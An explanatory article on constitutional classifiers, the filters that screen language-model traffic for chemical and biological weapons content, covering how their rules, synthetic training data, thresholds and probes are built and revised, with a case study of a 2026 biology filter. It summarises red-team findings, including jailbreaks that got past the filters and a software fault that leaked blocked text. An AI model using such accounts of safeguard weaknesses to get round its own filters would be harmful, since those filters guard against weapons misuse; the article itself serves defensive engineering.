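# Revising Constitutional Classifiers: Rewriting the Rules, Regenerating the Data and Retraining

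## What are constitutional classifiers?

Constitutional classifiers are filters that work alongside a large language model. They check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content forbidden by a written set of rules called the classifier constitution. The filters learn these rules indirectly, by training on a large number of example conversations that a language model writes from the constitution. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced them in January 2025 in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

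Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some ways of prompting a model, called jailbreaks, get past that training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no protection beyond its ordinary safety training, refused only 14% of the jailbreaks in a test set. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed, correct answers in a row, and could use a universal jailbreak to get them.

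In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that when they trained the model itself on successful attacks, what it learned did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A separate filter does not change the training of the model whose inputs and outputs it checks. A developer can also remove the filter for particular customers, and Anthropic gives some users access to models without these filters. The drawbacks are that a second model must run beside the first and that the filter adds mistaken refusals of its own. The filter works alongside other safeguards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer one, in which Claude assesses each conversation after it has responded.

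### The two lists

The 2025 paper includes a complete classifier constitution for one subject, chemical weapons. It consists of a list of harmful categories to block and a list of harmless categories to allow. Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), illustrates the distinction with a short example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

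The harmful list takes up less than half a page. Its main entry covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating, weaponizing or delivering a Schedule 1 chemical (the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly). Another entry covers ways around export controls, supplier checks and order screening, and also applies to Schedule 2 chemicals. The list ends with information on how to access chemical laboratories and on when and where chemical research takes place.

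The harmless list is much longer and falls into three groups. Harmless chemistry has about forty entries, including cooking, fireworks, batteries, wastewater treatment and high-school laboratory procedures. The group also covers "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", so which list content belongs on depends on how specific it is as well as its topic.

The list of things to allow includes a category called harmful non-chemistry, which covers building a gun at home, making a fake ID, running a phishing scam and hacking into a hospital. Anthropic does not approve of any of these, but this filter is meant to catch only harmful chemistry. The guarded model's own training and any other safeguards have to handle other harmful requests. Some entries in the category, such as circumventing export controls for animals, closely resemble entries on the harmful list.

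The harmless topics outside chemistry range from gardening advice to writing a film review. Here too, a few entries use vocabulary from the harmful list in an innocent context: purifying natural gas, accessing a college laboratory, and developing "release systems" for a computer program. The paper does not explain each entry, but they are probably meant to stop the classifier from reacting to words like "purification" in any context. The classifiers caught far fewer attacks when the researchers trained them without the harmless list. Other developers have taken up the same idea. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier with openly available weights, builds its constitution from both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support.

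A classifier constitution is different from *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. A classifier constitution is a list of content categories used to generate training data for a filter separate from Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude itself. It is an essay about character, written primarily for Claude, and is more than 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*). The two documents overlap a little, because *Claude's Constitution* also rules out help with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). But editing the classifier constitution's chemical-weapons lists would change what the filter blocks, not Claude's character.

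### From rules to a trained filter

Sharma and colleagues started with a helpful-only model, a language model trained to answer every request, because an ordinary model would refuse to write much of what the filter has to learn to recognise. They had it write requests that span the categories of both lists, and then write harmful and harmless answers to those requests. The resulting training examples are synthetic data, meaning they were written by a model rather than collected from users.

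Even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses or goes off topic, and its answer can end up in the training set as an example of dangerous content when it contains none. The researchers therefore prompted another language model to find and remove accidental refusals. They consider this cleaning one of the details that matter most to the classifier's quality.

The next step is augmentation, which rewrites an example while keeping its meaning and label. The researchers translated examples into other languages, paraphrased them, changed the surrounding instructions, recast them in the style of known attacks, and combined these changes. One harmful request can become many training examples that look quite different. The researchers also added a fixed pool of benign material to reduce mistaken blocks. Outside contractors supplied this material, and none of it came from Claude users' conversations.

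The researchers also trained the first prototype on attacks that a model invented on request. They left this source out of the chemical-weapons version because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories and blurred the distinction the classifier was meant to learn.

The team then fine-tuned a language model on this data, meaning they continued training an existing model on this one task. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that had not yet had any safety training. Versions with safety training did worse, probably because they had already learned a broader notion of harm. Such a model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while the lists here are specifically about chemical weapons. When the finished input classifier runs, it receives a fixed prompt that describes the task in general terms and leaves out the two lists, so it has to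 have learned the finer distinctions from the training examples.

An alternative to fine-tuning is a prompted classifier, which is a general language model that judges content from instructions in its prompt. The researchers tested several of these, and in those tests the fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

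A trained classifier produces a score, roughly its estimate of the probability that the content is forbidden. The developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks content that scores above it. The system makes a false positive error when it blocks allowed content, and a false negative error when it lets forbidden content through.

In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000 conversations, of which the rules forbid 10 and allow 990. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 9 of the forbidden conversations and 20 of the allowed ones. That is one false negative and 20 false positives, a false-positive rate of about 2%. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8 without retraining the classifier, it blocks only 7 of the forbidden conversations and 4 of the allowed ones, which is three false negatives and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Although a 2% rate sounds small, 20 of the 29 conversations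 blocked at the lower threshold were allowed by the rules. Because forbidden requests are rare, most of the people such a filter stops may well be ordinary users.

The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its designers put robustness first in both the design and the thresholds. That rate was too high for a commercial product, so for the improved version they chose thresholds by testing candidate values on both attack attempts and ordinary conversations.

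### How the design has changed

The 2025 system used two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's request. The output classifier read the model's answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and estimated after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If that estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Users could therefore see text as the model produced it instead of waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

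The output classifier did not see the request, however, and some answers look harmless without it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Red teamers, who try to get forbidden content past the safeguards, tested both designs. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack drew substantially harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate per query was about half as high for the exchange classifier, though an estimate based on two vulnerabilities is very uncertain. The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run.

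To bring the cost down, the team arranged classifiers in a cascade. A cheap first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Since the first stage only escalates and never refuses, it can afford to be wrong often. In the final version the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. Reading them costs next to nothing. In a month-long trial the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the raw scores of the two:

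final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on some of the same conversations they used for the larger classifiers. The written rules therefore shape both stages, even though the probe is very different from a fine-tuned language model.

Classifiers of this kind now guard publicly available models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* dates the rollout of the newer, cheaper system to early 2026. A blocked request no longer always ends in a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology request to Claude Fable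 5 is blocked, a less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

### What the published figures show

The table compares the 2025 system, which covered chemical weapons, with the cascade of January 2026. The 2025 column is out of date, since it describes filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old. The compute figure for the later system is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, taken from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

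| | 2025 system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attack attempts blocked | 95% (14% without classifiers) | no figure on the same test |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra compute | 23.7% | about 1% |

"Held-out" means the attacks used methods absent from the training data. The later system has no comparable number because its developers relied on human testers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Participants did find a universal jailbreak for the 2025 design during a week-long public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025.

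The two refusal figures behind Anthropic's reported 87% drop are a poor basis for comparison. The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. The 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the new system ran on live traffic and its developers recorded its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older two-classifier design. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, a much smaller gain than the saving in compute.

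An average over all traffic also understates how often the classifiers wrongly flag questions from people such as chemists, whose legitimate work is close to what the classifiers are meant to block. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### The promise of easy revision

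Besides reporting good figures, Sharma and colleagues claim that developers can "rapidly adapt to new threat models through constitution updates". Because the rules are in plain language and the training examples come from the rules, a developer who wants to change what the filter blocks can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again. They report having adapted their own classifiers quickly, and without collecting data by hand, when they noticed weaknesses during development. They also trained working classifiers on two constitutions, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for chemical weapons alone. This is good evidence that the pipeline can serve more than one set of rules, but weaker evidence about speed, because between the two the team also enlarged the training set, added augmentations and switched to a smaller underlying model.

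## What has to be redone when a rule changes?

Editing a classifier constitution has no effect on the live filter until the developer rebuilds everything derived from the edited sentence. A helpful-only model used that sentence to write requests and answers, and augmentation multiplied them. The developer trained the classifier on these examples, which set its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and then fitted a threshold to its scores. The probe and the tests also depend on the sentence. When Anthropic narrowed the biology rules for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, it rewrote the constitution, asked experts for comments, updated the training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

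Suppose a filter's harmful list includes the entry "any question about poisons". The filter blocks people who want to poison someone, but it also blocks a mother who asks about her child's blood lead level and a doctor who asks what a high carbon monoxide reading means. The developer decides to allow doctors' and patients' questions about test results and keep blocking all other questions about poisons.

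### The wording and the rules around it

The developer has to add "interpreting medical test results" to the constitution's harmless list and also narrow the entry on the harmful list, which covers every question about poisons. With only the first edit, the two lists would contradict each other. The helpful-only model writes requests for the categories on both lists, so it could write questions about lead tests for both, and the training set would contain near-identical questions with opposite labels.

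"Doctors' and patients' questions" is also a poor criterion for a filter, because a filter can't check who typed the text. The rule has to describe what the question asks for, such as what a result means for someone's health or treatment. Some cases will still be unclear, because a toxicologist and a poisoner would both need to know which poisons a routine blood test misses. The old rule blocked that question, but under the new one somebody has to decide whether to allow it. If the constitution doesn't cover it, the decision is left to the model that writes the examples, which may label it differently from one example to the next.

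Changing one rule can also create conflicts with neighbouring rules. The chemical-weapons constitution of 2025 allows questions about common medications, and a constitution with a similar entry would now have two permissions and one prohibition relevant to a paracetamol overdose. The developer may need to write down which entry takes priority. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter from Ant Group that receives its rules along with each request. The filter's developers practised on edits that widened or narrowed a rule, added exemptions, changed what evidence or intent it requires, or changed its priority over other rules. Any of these edits can change the correct label of an example even if its text stays the same.

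Part of the policy may not be on either of the two lists. The fixed prompt that Sharma and colleagues gave their input classifier bans coded communication, a rule that appears on neither list. If the prompt in the poisons example mentions "questions about poisons", the retrained classifier will keep receiving the old rule with every request until someone edits the prompt too.

### New requests, answers and copies

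The helpful-only model now has to write the many kinds of questions that worried parents, nurses and specialists might ask about test results. It also has to write new examples of the poison questions that are still forbidden.

The developer has to check the answers separately, because allowing a question does not make every answer to it acceptable. Under the new rule, an answer to a test-result question may explain the normal range for blood lead, but it still may not explain how to poison someone without raising suspicion. The developer therefore cannot relabel all the old answers to these questions as harmless. Labeling mistakes do serious damage to an output classifier of the 2025 design, because training compares its estimate after every token with the one label on the whole answer, so a wrong label on a 400-token answer produces 400 wrong corrections.

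Augmentation comes next, and it gives each altered example the same label as the original. Under the old rule, a loose translation did little damage. "What does my lead result mean?" might have become "What does lead do to the body?", but the filter was supposed to block both. The new rule treats the two questions differently, so the same mistranslation now produces a mislabelled example. *SingGuard* checks every translated example again under the same rules and discards those whose meaning has changed. Sharma and colleagues used a similar check for their test prompts. They compared the answer to each rewritten prompt with the answer to the original and removed prompts whose answers had too little in common.

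### Old examples with the wrong label

Adding new examples is easier than fixing the old ones. The training set already contains questions about test results, all labeled "harmful" because the old rule blocked everything about poisons. These labels contradict the new rule, so the developer has to find them and either correct them or drop the examples.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the old data contains 600 questions about test results, each with five augmented copies, for a total of 3,600 examples labelled harmful. The developer adds 1,000 new ones labelled harmless without removing the old ones. If the classifier cannot tell the old questions from the new, cross-entropy, the penalty used in this sort of training, is smallest when the classifier's score equals the share labelled harmful, here 3,600 out of 4,600, or 78%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still blocks test-result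 questions, even though the constitution now allows them and the new examples are all labelled correctly. Removing half of the old examples lowers the score to 64%, which is still above the threshold. Removing nine-tenths lowers it to 26%, and the questions get through.

The affected examples are hard to find because the old category was so broad. A "poisons" tag doesn't distinguish test results from anything else, and a keyword search will miss many of the translated and disguised copies. In practice, a language model with the new rule in its prompt has to read the examples one by one. This takes much less work if every copy is linked to its original, because developers can then find all the copies of a corrected original. It also helps to know which rules each dataset came from. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image filter whose developers start the policy, dataset and model together as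 version V0 and update all three as they go.

Model-assisted relabelling also makes errors. SingGuard's developers had several language models label examples and kept only those on which the models agreed. The resulting labels reached "over 0.9 accuracy" against human labels, so up to a tenth may still have been wrong. In *Protect* (2025), which describes a filter for business use, a stronger model changed about 21% of the original labels in the training set, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as violations, even though no rule had changed. A developer who relabels everything after a small edit may therefore change many labels for reasons unrelated to the edit. It is better to apply the new judgements only to examples the edit could affect. Where the models disagree, dropping the example is safer, provided enough good ones remain.

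The best measurements of the problem come from advertising. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Tencent's ad moderation in *ARGUS*. New rules there had banned, for example, tutoring ads that play on parents' anxiety, but the archive contained many ads that moderators had marked as compliant before the bans. The table gives recall, the share of violating ads that the model caught, for one model trained in four ways.

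| Training data | Recall on old rules | Recall on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples only | 85.8% | 44.3% |
| New-rule examples only | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| New-rule examples plus about 40% of the old ones, labels unchanged | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| Old labels corrected as well | 84.1% | 83.6% |

For the last row, the model in training argued that an old ad broke the new rules, a second model defended the ad, and a third decided between them. Correcting the labels raised performance on the new rules by about ten points compared with mixing in the old data unchanged. Some of that gain may have come from other changes, because the researchers also switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, and gave hard cases an extra round of debate. All the rule changes were also new prohibitions. Still, the table is fairly strong evidence that leaving old labels in place hurts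 performance on the new rules.

### Regenerating everything or only a part

The developer can regenerate all the synthetic data from the new constitution, or only the data for the affected categories.

Full regeneration fixes stale labels more thoroughly because it replaces every synthetic example made under the old rules. The developer still has to check material that was not generated from the constitution, such as the pool of benign text from contractors or any red-team transcripts used in training. Apart from cost, the main drawback is that everything changes at once. A second run produces different questions about fireworks and gardening, and it may use a newer model that writes differently. If the new classifier then starts blocking questions about fireworks, the developer cannot easily tell whether the cause is the poisons edit or chance differences in the new data. Regeneration may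 also remove examples that the team added by hand to fix a particular weakness.

Regenerating only the data for the categories a rule change affects leaves the other categories as they were, so a change in behaviour is easier to trace. But the developer has to know which categories the edit affects, and one topic can appear in several. Poisons, for example, appear under medications, household chemicals, gardening and crime fiction.

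A less obvious risk is that the classifier may learn to tell two models' writing styles apart instead of learning the rule. This could happen if a new model writes the allowed test-result questions and an older model wrote the forbidden poison questions. The classifier would then do well on evaluation questions from the same two models and badly on questions from people. *SingGuard* describes a related failure, in which filters learn to associate surface patterns with fixed labels. Regenerating the forbidden and allowed examples together, with the same model, should remove most of the difference in style.

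Even if the developer regenerates only part of the data, the classifier has to train on the whole set. When Ji and colleagues trained a model on new-rule examples alone, it caught only 43% of violations of the old rules. Harmless examples from remote topics, such as gardening, evidently also help a classifier learn where forbidden chemistry begins. Sharma and colleagues left out each of the harmless list's three groups in turn, and each omission made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

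Sharma and colleagues did not compare regenerating all the data with regenerating part of it, so the choice is a matter of judgement. For a small edit like the one about poisons, it seems reasonable to regenerate the poisons category and its neighbours on both lists, recheck every other example that mentions a poison, and keep the rest. There is a stronger case for regenerating everything when the whole constitution is rewritten.

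### Permissions and prohibitions need different examples

The poisons edit loosens the rule, so the classifier needs training examples that are allowed but close to the boundary. These include questions about lead, arsenic and carbon monoxide readings, which share most of their vocabulary with the forbidden questions. More questions about gardening would not help. The classifier also needs forbidden questions to contrast with the allowed ones. Sharma and colleagues report trying a modest version of this in preliminary experiments. They added harmless categories that an earlier classifier had tended to block, retrained, and got fewer false positives.

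*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) builds such examples in pairs for an image filter. Each pair uses the same image with two different rules, so the correct decision is pass under one and block under the other. This works because the filter receives the current rule with each image. A constitutional classifier has its detailed rules built into its weights, so giving one text two labels is not useful. The nearest equivalent is a pair of questions that differ only in the detail that determines the label under the rule, such as what a high arsenic reading means for a patient and how to stop a poisoning from showing up in the test.

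This is in some tension with Sharma and colleagues' advice to keep benign attack examples away from the boundary. They drew that lesson from model-invented attack data, which they left out of the chemical-weapons version. The two positions are compatible if the trouble came from wrong labels rather than from closeness to the boundary, but their paper doesn't settle that. Labels near a boundary are hard to get right. People who judged PolicyShiftGuard's test images without seeing the official answers were 88% accurate on one test set and 90% on the other. Cunningham and colleagues still list synthetic data aimed at the intended boundary as future work.

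When a developer tightens a rule, a helpful-only model has to write new harmful examples. Suppose the developer of the poisons filter first allowed questions about which poisons a blood test misses, but later decides to forbid them. Existing examples of these questions are now wrongly labelled harmless, and some may be in the fixed benign pool, which the developer has so far treated as entirely harmless. The developer also has to pair the new harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic, or the classifier will learn to block the whole topic. When Sharma and colleagues added automatically generated attacks to their training data, they balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

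### Where retraining starts

Once the data is ready, the developer has to choose a model to train. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same data and training settings for each. The first was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The second had been through Anthropic's usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third had further training to help with all requests, including harmful ones. The base model produced the best input and output classifiers.

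The researchers attribute the safety-trained model's worse performance to the broader notion of harm it has already learned. The experiment does not prove this, and the version trained to help with everything also did worse than the base model, so a tendency to refuse cannot fully explain the gap.

The experiment did not test continuing to train the old classifier on the revised data, the option a developer in a hurry would find most tempting, so its effects can only be inferred. The old poisons classifier was trained to apply the rule that the developer has just abandoned. If a general tendency to treat dangerous-sounding topics as harmful interferes with retraining, a specific habit of blocking questions about lead tests might interfere more. On the other hand, the old classifier already handles nearly everything else as the new constitution requires, unlike a model with ordinary safety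 training. The likely danger is therefore that the retrained classifier would do well overall but still block questions that the changed rule now allows.

Some evidence suggests that an existing classifier can be adapted without starting afresh. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that a safety classifier trained on one set of categories adapted quickly to another. With 20% of the new training data, it performed about as well as Llama2-7b, a general model without that earlier training, did with all of it. This is very useful when examples are scarce, but less so for a developer who can generate them at will. The result also covers only overall performance, with no separate figure for content whose label had reversed. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the developers updated one filter for ten kinds of attack in succession, and it still blocked 98% on average. Those updates required the filter to recognise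 new forms of forbidden content, but not to allow anything it had learned to block.

On balance, starting from the base model seems safer when a revision loosens the rules. The case for doing so is weaker when the revision only adds to the harmful list. A developer could decide for a particular revision by training both ways and comparing the classifiers on test-result questions.

### Setting the threshold again

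A retrained classifier produces different scores, so a threshold of, say, 0.6 no longer means what it did. Sharma and colleagues published their procedure for choosing new ones. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that detected the most jailbreak attempts while the full system stayed within three limits:

- on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the model had without classifiers
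- on single-turn WildChat requests, at most 5% false positives in total
- on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, at most 5 percentage points more than without classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues later used a simpler and stricter target, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

Because the limits on false positives are fixed, better examples of allowed content can improve the detection of forbidden content. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about blood tests, the developer has to keep the threshold high to stay within those limits. Once those scores drop, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks. This is probably why including the harmless-list examples raised robustness by over 40% in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

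However, the procedure does not show whether a revision worked. If one WildChat conversation in a thousand were about a toxicology result, a classifier that blocked all of them would use only 0.1 of the permitted 0.5 percentage points. It could pass all three limits without applying the new permission. When a revision tightens a rule and the new prohibition covers some WildChat conversations, correct blocks will count as false positives until someone removes or relabels those conversations.

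### The probe

In the newer cascade the developer also has to retrain the probe. For each token it calculates

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of the guarded model's activations, W is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The list is long, because Cunningham and colleagues got the best results from a probe that reads every layer of the model.

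Those weights fit only one model. The number in position 5,000 may rise when the text is about medicine in one model and when it is about something unrelated in another, whose list may also be a different length. So a new guarded model needs a new probe even if no rule has changed. Cunningham and colleagues used one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments and another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the trial on live traffic. A separate classifier reads text, so developers can in principle keep it when the guarded model changes, although they need to check its threshold.

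A probe can also learn an old rule from a classifier used to label its training data. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the original yes-or-no labels with scores from a larger constitutional classifier. A developer who does this after a revision has to retrain the larger classifier first. The original labels worked about equally well, so using the scores is optional. The probe also needed only about a quarter of the training exchanges.

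If the developer retrains the main classifier but forgets the probe, the effect depends on whether the rule was loosened or tightened. After a loosening, the old probe might give a question about a lead test a raw score of +3, where anything above zero means "probably forbidden", while the new classifier gives it −2. With the published weights, the combined score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75. This is above zero, so the old rule still applies. After a tightening, the old probe gives newly forbidden questions a low score and does not escalate them, so the retrained classifier never receives them. The first error annoys users, who may complain, but the second can go unnoticed.

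### The tests

The test set also has outdated labels. Blocking a question about blood tests used to count as a success, but under the new rule it is a false positive. If the developer doesn't relabel these questions as harmless, the new classifier will score worse the better it follows the rule.

Attack grading also depends on the constitution. Sharma and colleagues judged whether an attack had worked by comparing the answer with a rubric, a list of key points from a helpful-only model's answer to the same question. The prompt that generates these rubrics includes the classifier constitution's harmful topics and some harmless ones, so that the rubric focuses on dangerous details. After the poisons edit, an answer explaining what a lead level means might still earn points under an old rubric and be counted as a successful attack, even though the filter was right to let it through.

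The developer also needs new tests at the revised boundary, separate from the examples used to work out the revision. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, divides the examples before anyone changes a rule. It uses one pool to find problems and propose changes, and the others only to judge the result. Near-duplicates and variants of one attack stay in the same pool so that, for example, the French version of a training question doesn't appear in the test and make the classifier look better than it is. A stronger model judges unlabelled examples from live use without seeing the filter's decisions, and separate reviewers examine the disagreements along with a sample of the agreements. A disagreement does not automatically count as the filter's error, which is sensible just after a rule change, when the judge may have misread the new wording.

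Further tests check for damage elsewhere, such as the return of an old weakness, and the last ones run on the assembled system. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak from the first public red-teaming programme to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. A revision can introduce such faults because the developer may be replacing the fixed prompt, the classifier, the probe and the thresholds at the same time, and if any old part remains, the old poisons rule stays partly in force.

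## What happened when Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for Claude Fable 5?

The best-documented public revision of a constitutional classifier is the one for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model to date. Almost every question about biology set off a filter, and eight weeks later Anthropic replaced it with one trained on a rewritten constitution.

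### The launch filter

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes two versions of the same model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and classifiers screened its traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects.

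*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Developers who used the model through the API, the interface for building software on it, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. By August the fallback for biology was the newer Claude Opus 5, so users lost less when a question was blocked than they had in June.

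Anthropic's product head, Dianne Penn, said that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic expected to block some benign requests at first and planned to improve the safeguards after launch.

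According to the launch announcement, safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions probably have nothing to do with biology, so the average could be that low even if the filter stopped a biology student at nearly every question.

Users had the model for only a few days. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order over national security concerns, and Anthropic disabled both versions. Fable 5 was available again by 1 July, with a biology filter as broad as before.

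### What users met

People who tried the restored model posted screenshots of blocked school-level questions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects several, including one about mitochondria and the caterpillar question in its title. The physician Derya Unutmaz, who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, called the model "as useless as before" and said he would stop using it. The notice users saw said the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe, routine work.

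Screenshots show that such blocks happened, but not how often. In June, an outside tester who publishes as seconds0 tried the launch filter on 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The tester ran each question in a separate session and counted the blocks.

| MMLU subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
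| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

Opus 4.8 blocked none of the same 120 questions. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, so the gap between virology and high-school biology could easily be chance. But a filter with a true block rate of 80% for high-school biology would block all fifteen questions only about 4% of the time, so the true rate was probably higher.

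Blocking didn't increase with danger. The filter blocked school biology at least as often as virology, which is much closer to biological weapons, and it blocked nothing outside the life sciences and chemistry. This is what one would expect from a filter that had learned to recognise a subject. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, while the Fable 5 filter blocked 9 of the 15 chemistry questions here. The two systems differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for so large a gap is that Anthropic drew the boundary much more widely in 2026.

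Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, but the launch rules may not have allowed many of the blocked questions. If Anthropic wanted the launch filter to stop almost all biology, a classifier that stopped a question about caterpillars was working as intended. More training on the same rules would then have made it stop such questions more reliably, so Anthropic had to change the rules.

### Why Anthropic chose a broad filter

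Anthropic gave its reasons in the August announcement of the update. In testing, the company had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, while a wrongly blocked question was frustrating.

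That argument supports a strong filter, but the filter was broad enough to cover caterpillars because a more precise one would have taken longer to build. A classifier needs many rounds of adjustment before it can separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and Anthropic also has to test whether people can get around it. According to the company, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With a broad one, people who wanted the model for programming or office work could have it in June, while biology users would have to wait.

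The estimate of weeks or months is plausible, since the better filter arrived about two months after the launch. But instead of delaying, Anthropic might have avoided the most embarrassing screenshots by exempting school biology. The chemical-weapons constitution of 2025 already listed high-school laboratory procedures as harmless. It is hard to judge from outside whether the company could have safely added a similar exemption for biology before June. Attackers can disguise requests to fit any exempt category, and testing for this is the slow part of adding an exemption.

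### The rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the constitution over several weeks, mainly by adding detailed exemptions for benign uses. The broad prohibition presumably remained for research biology, with a much longer description of what it doesn't cover. This resembles the 2025 constitution, which has a long list of what counts as harmless.

Anthropic then asked internal and outside experts for feedback on the changes. It has not named the outside experts or said what they objected to. Experts can supply knowledge that the people who maintain the classifier may lack. For example, a clinician knows which questions come up on an ordinary ward, and a specialist in biological weapons knows which of those questions would also help an attacker.

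Anthropic then generated new training data based on the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. Before releasing the new classifier, Anthropic verified that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research, while letting through a wider range of benign requests. The announcement is no more specific than "generally" about how reliably the classifier triggers.

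The new classifier went live on 6 August in Anthropic's own apps and on its developer platform, and the company announced it the next day. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Until then, whether a question passed the classifier could depend on where the customer had bought access.

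Anthropic said the new rules should let people interpret lab results, understand symptoms, and learn biology in an educational setting. It also promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Toxicology remained blocked. A parent's question about a child's blood lead level falls under both rules, because it concerns a lab result and a toxic metal. Presumably the detailed exceptions settle cases like this, but Anthropic has not published them.

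### The safety margin

The announcement includes a diagram that arranges biology requests along a line. From left to right, the requests are clearly benign (dark green), very likely benign (light green), dual-use (orange) and clearly harmful (red). A vertical boundary marks where the classifier starts blocking, and everything to the right of it goes to the weaker model.

The light green band is the safety margin, where Anthropic deliberately blocks content that it thinks is probably fine. At launch, the boundary was far to the left, so the margin included a wide range of almost certainly harmless questions. The August update moved the boundary to the right, which narrowed the margin but did not remove it.

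A margin makes sense because a classifier can misjudge how dangerous a request is. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, the rules forbid everything from 60 up, and the classifier's estimate can be off by 15 points in either direction. A forbidden request at 60 may score 45, so the developer must block everything that scores 45 or more to be sure of catching it. But a harmless request at 30 may also score 45, so any request from 30 up risks being blocked.

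If retraining reduces the error to 5 points, the developer can move the boundary to 55 and still catch everything forbidden, while only requests from 50 upwards risk being blocked. The developer could also move the boundary to 55 without improving the classifier. Users would notice a similar drop in blocked requests, but some forbidden requests would get through.

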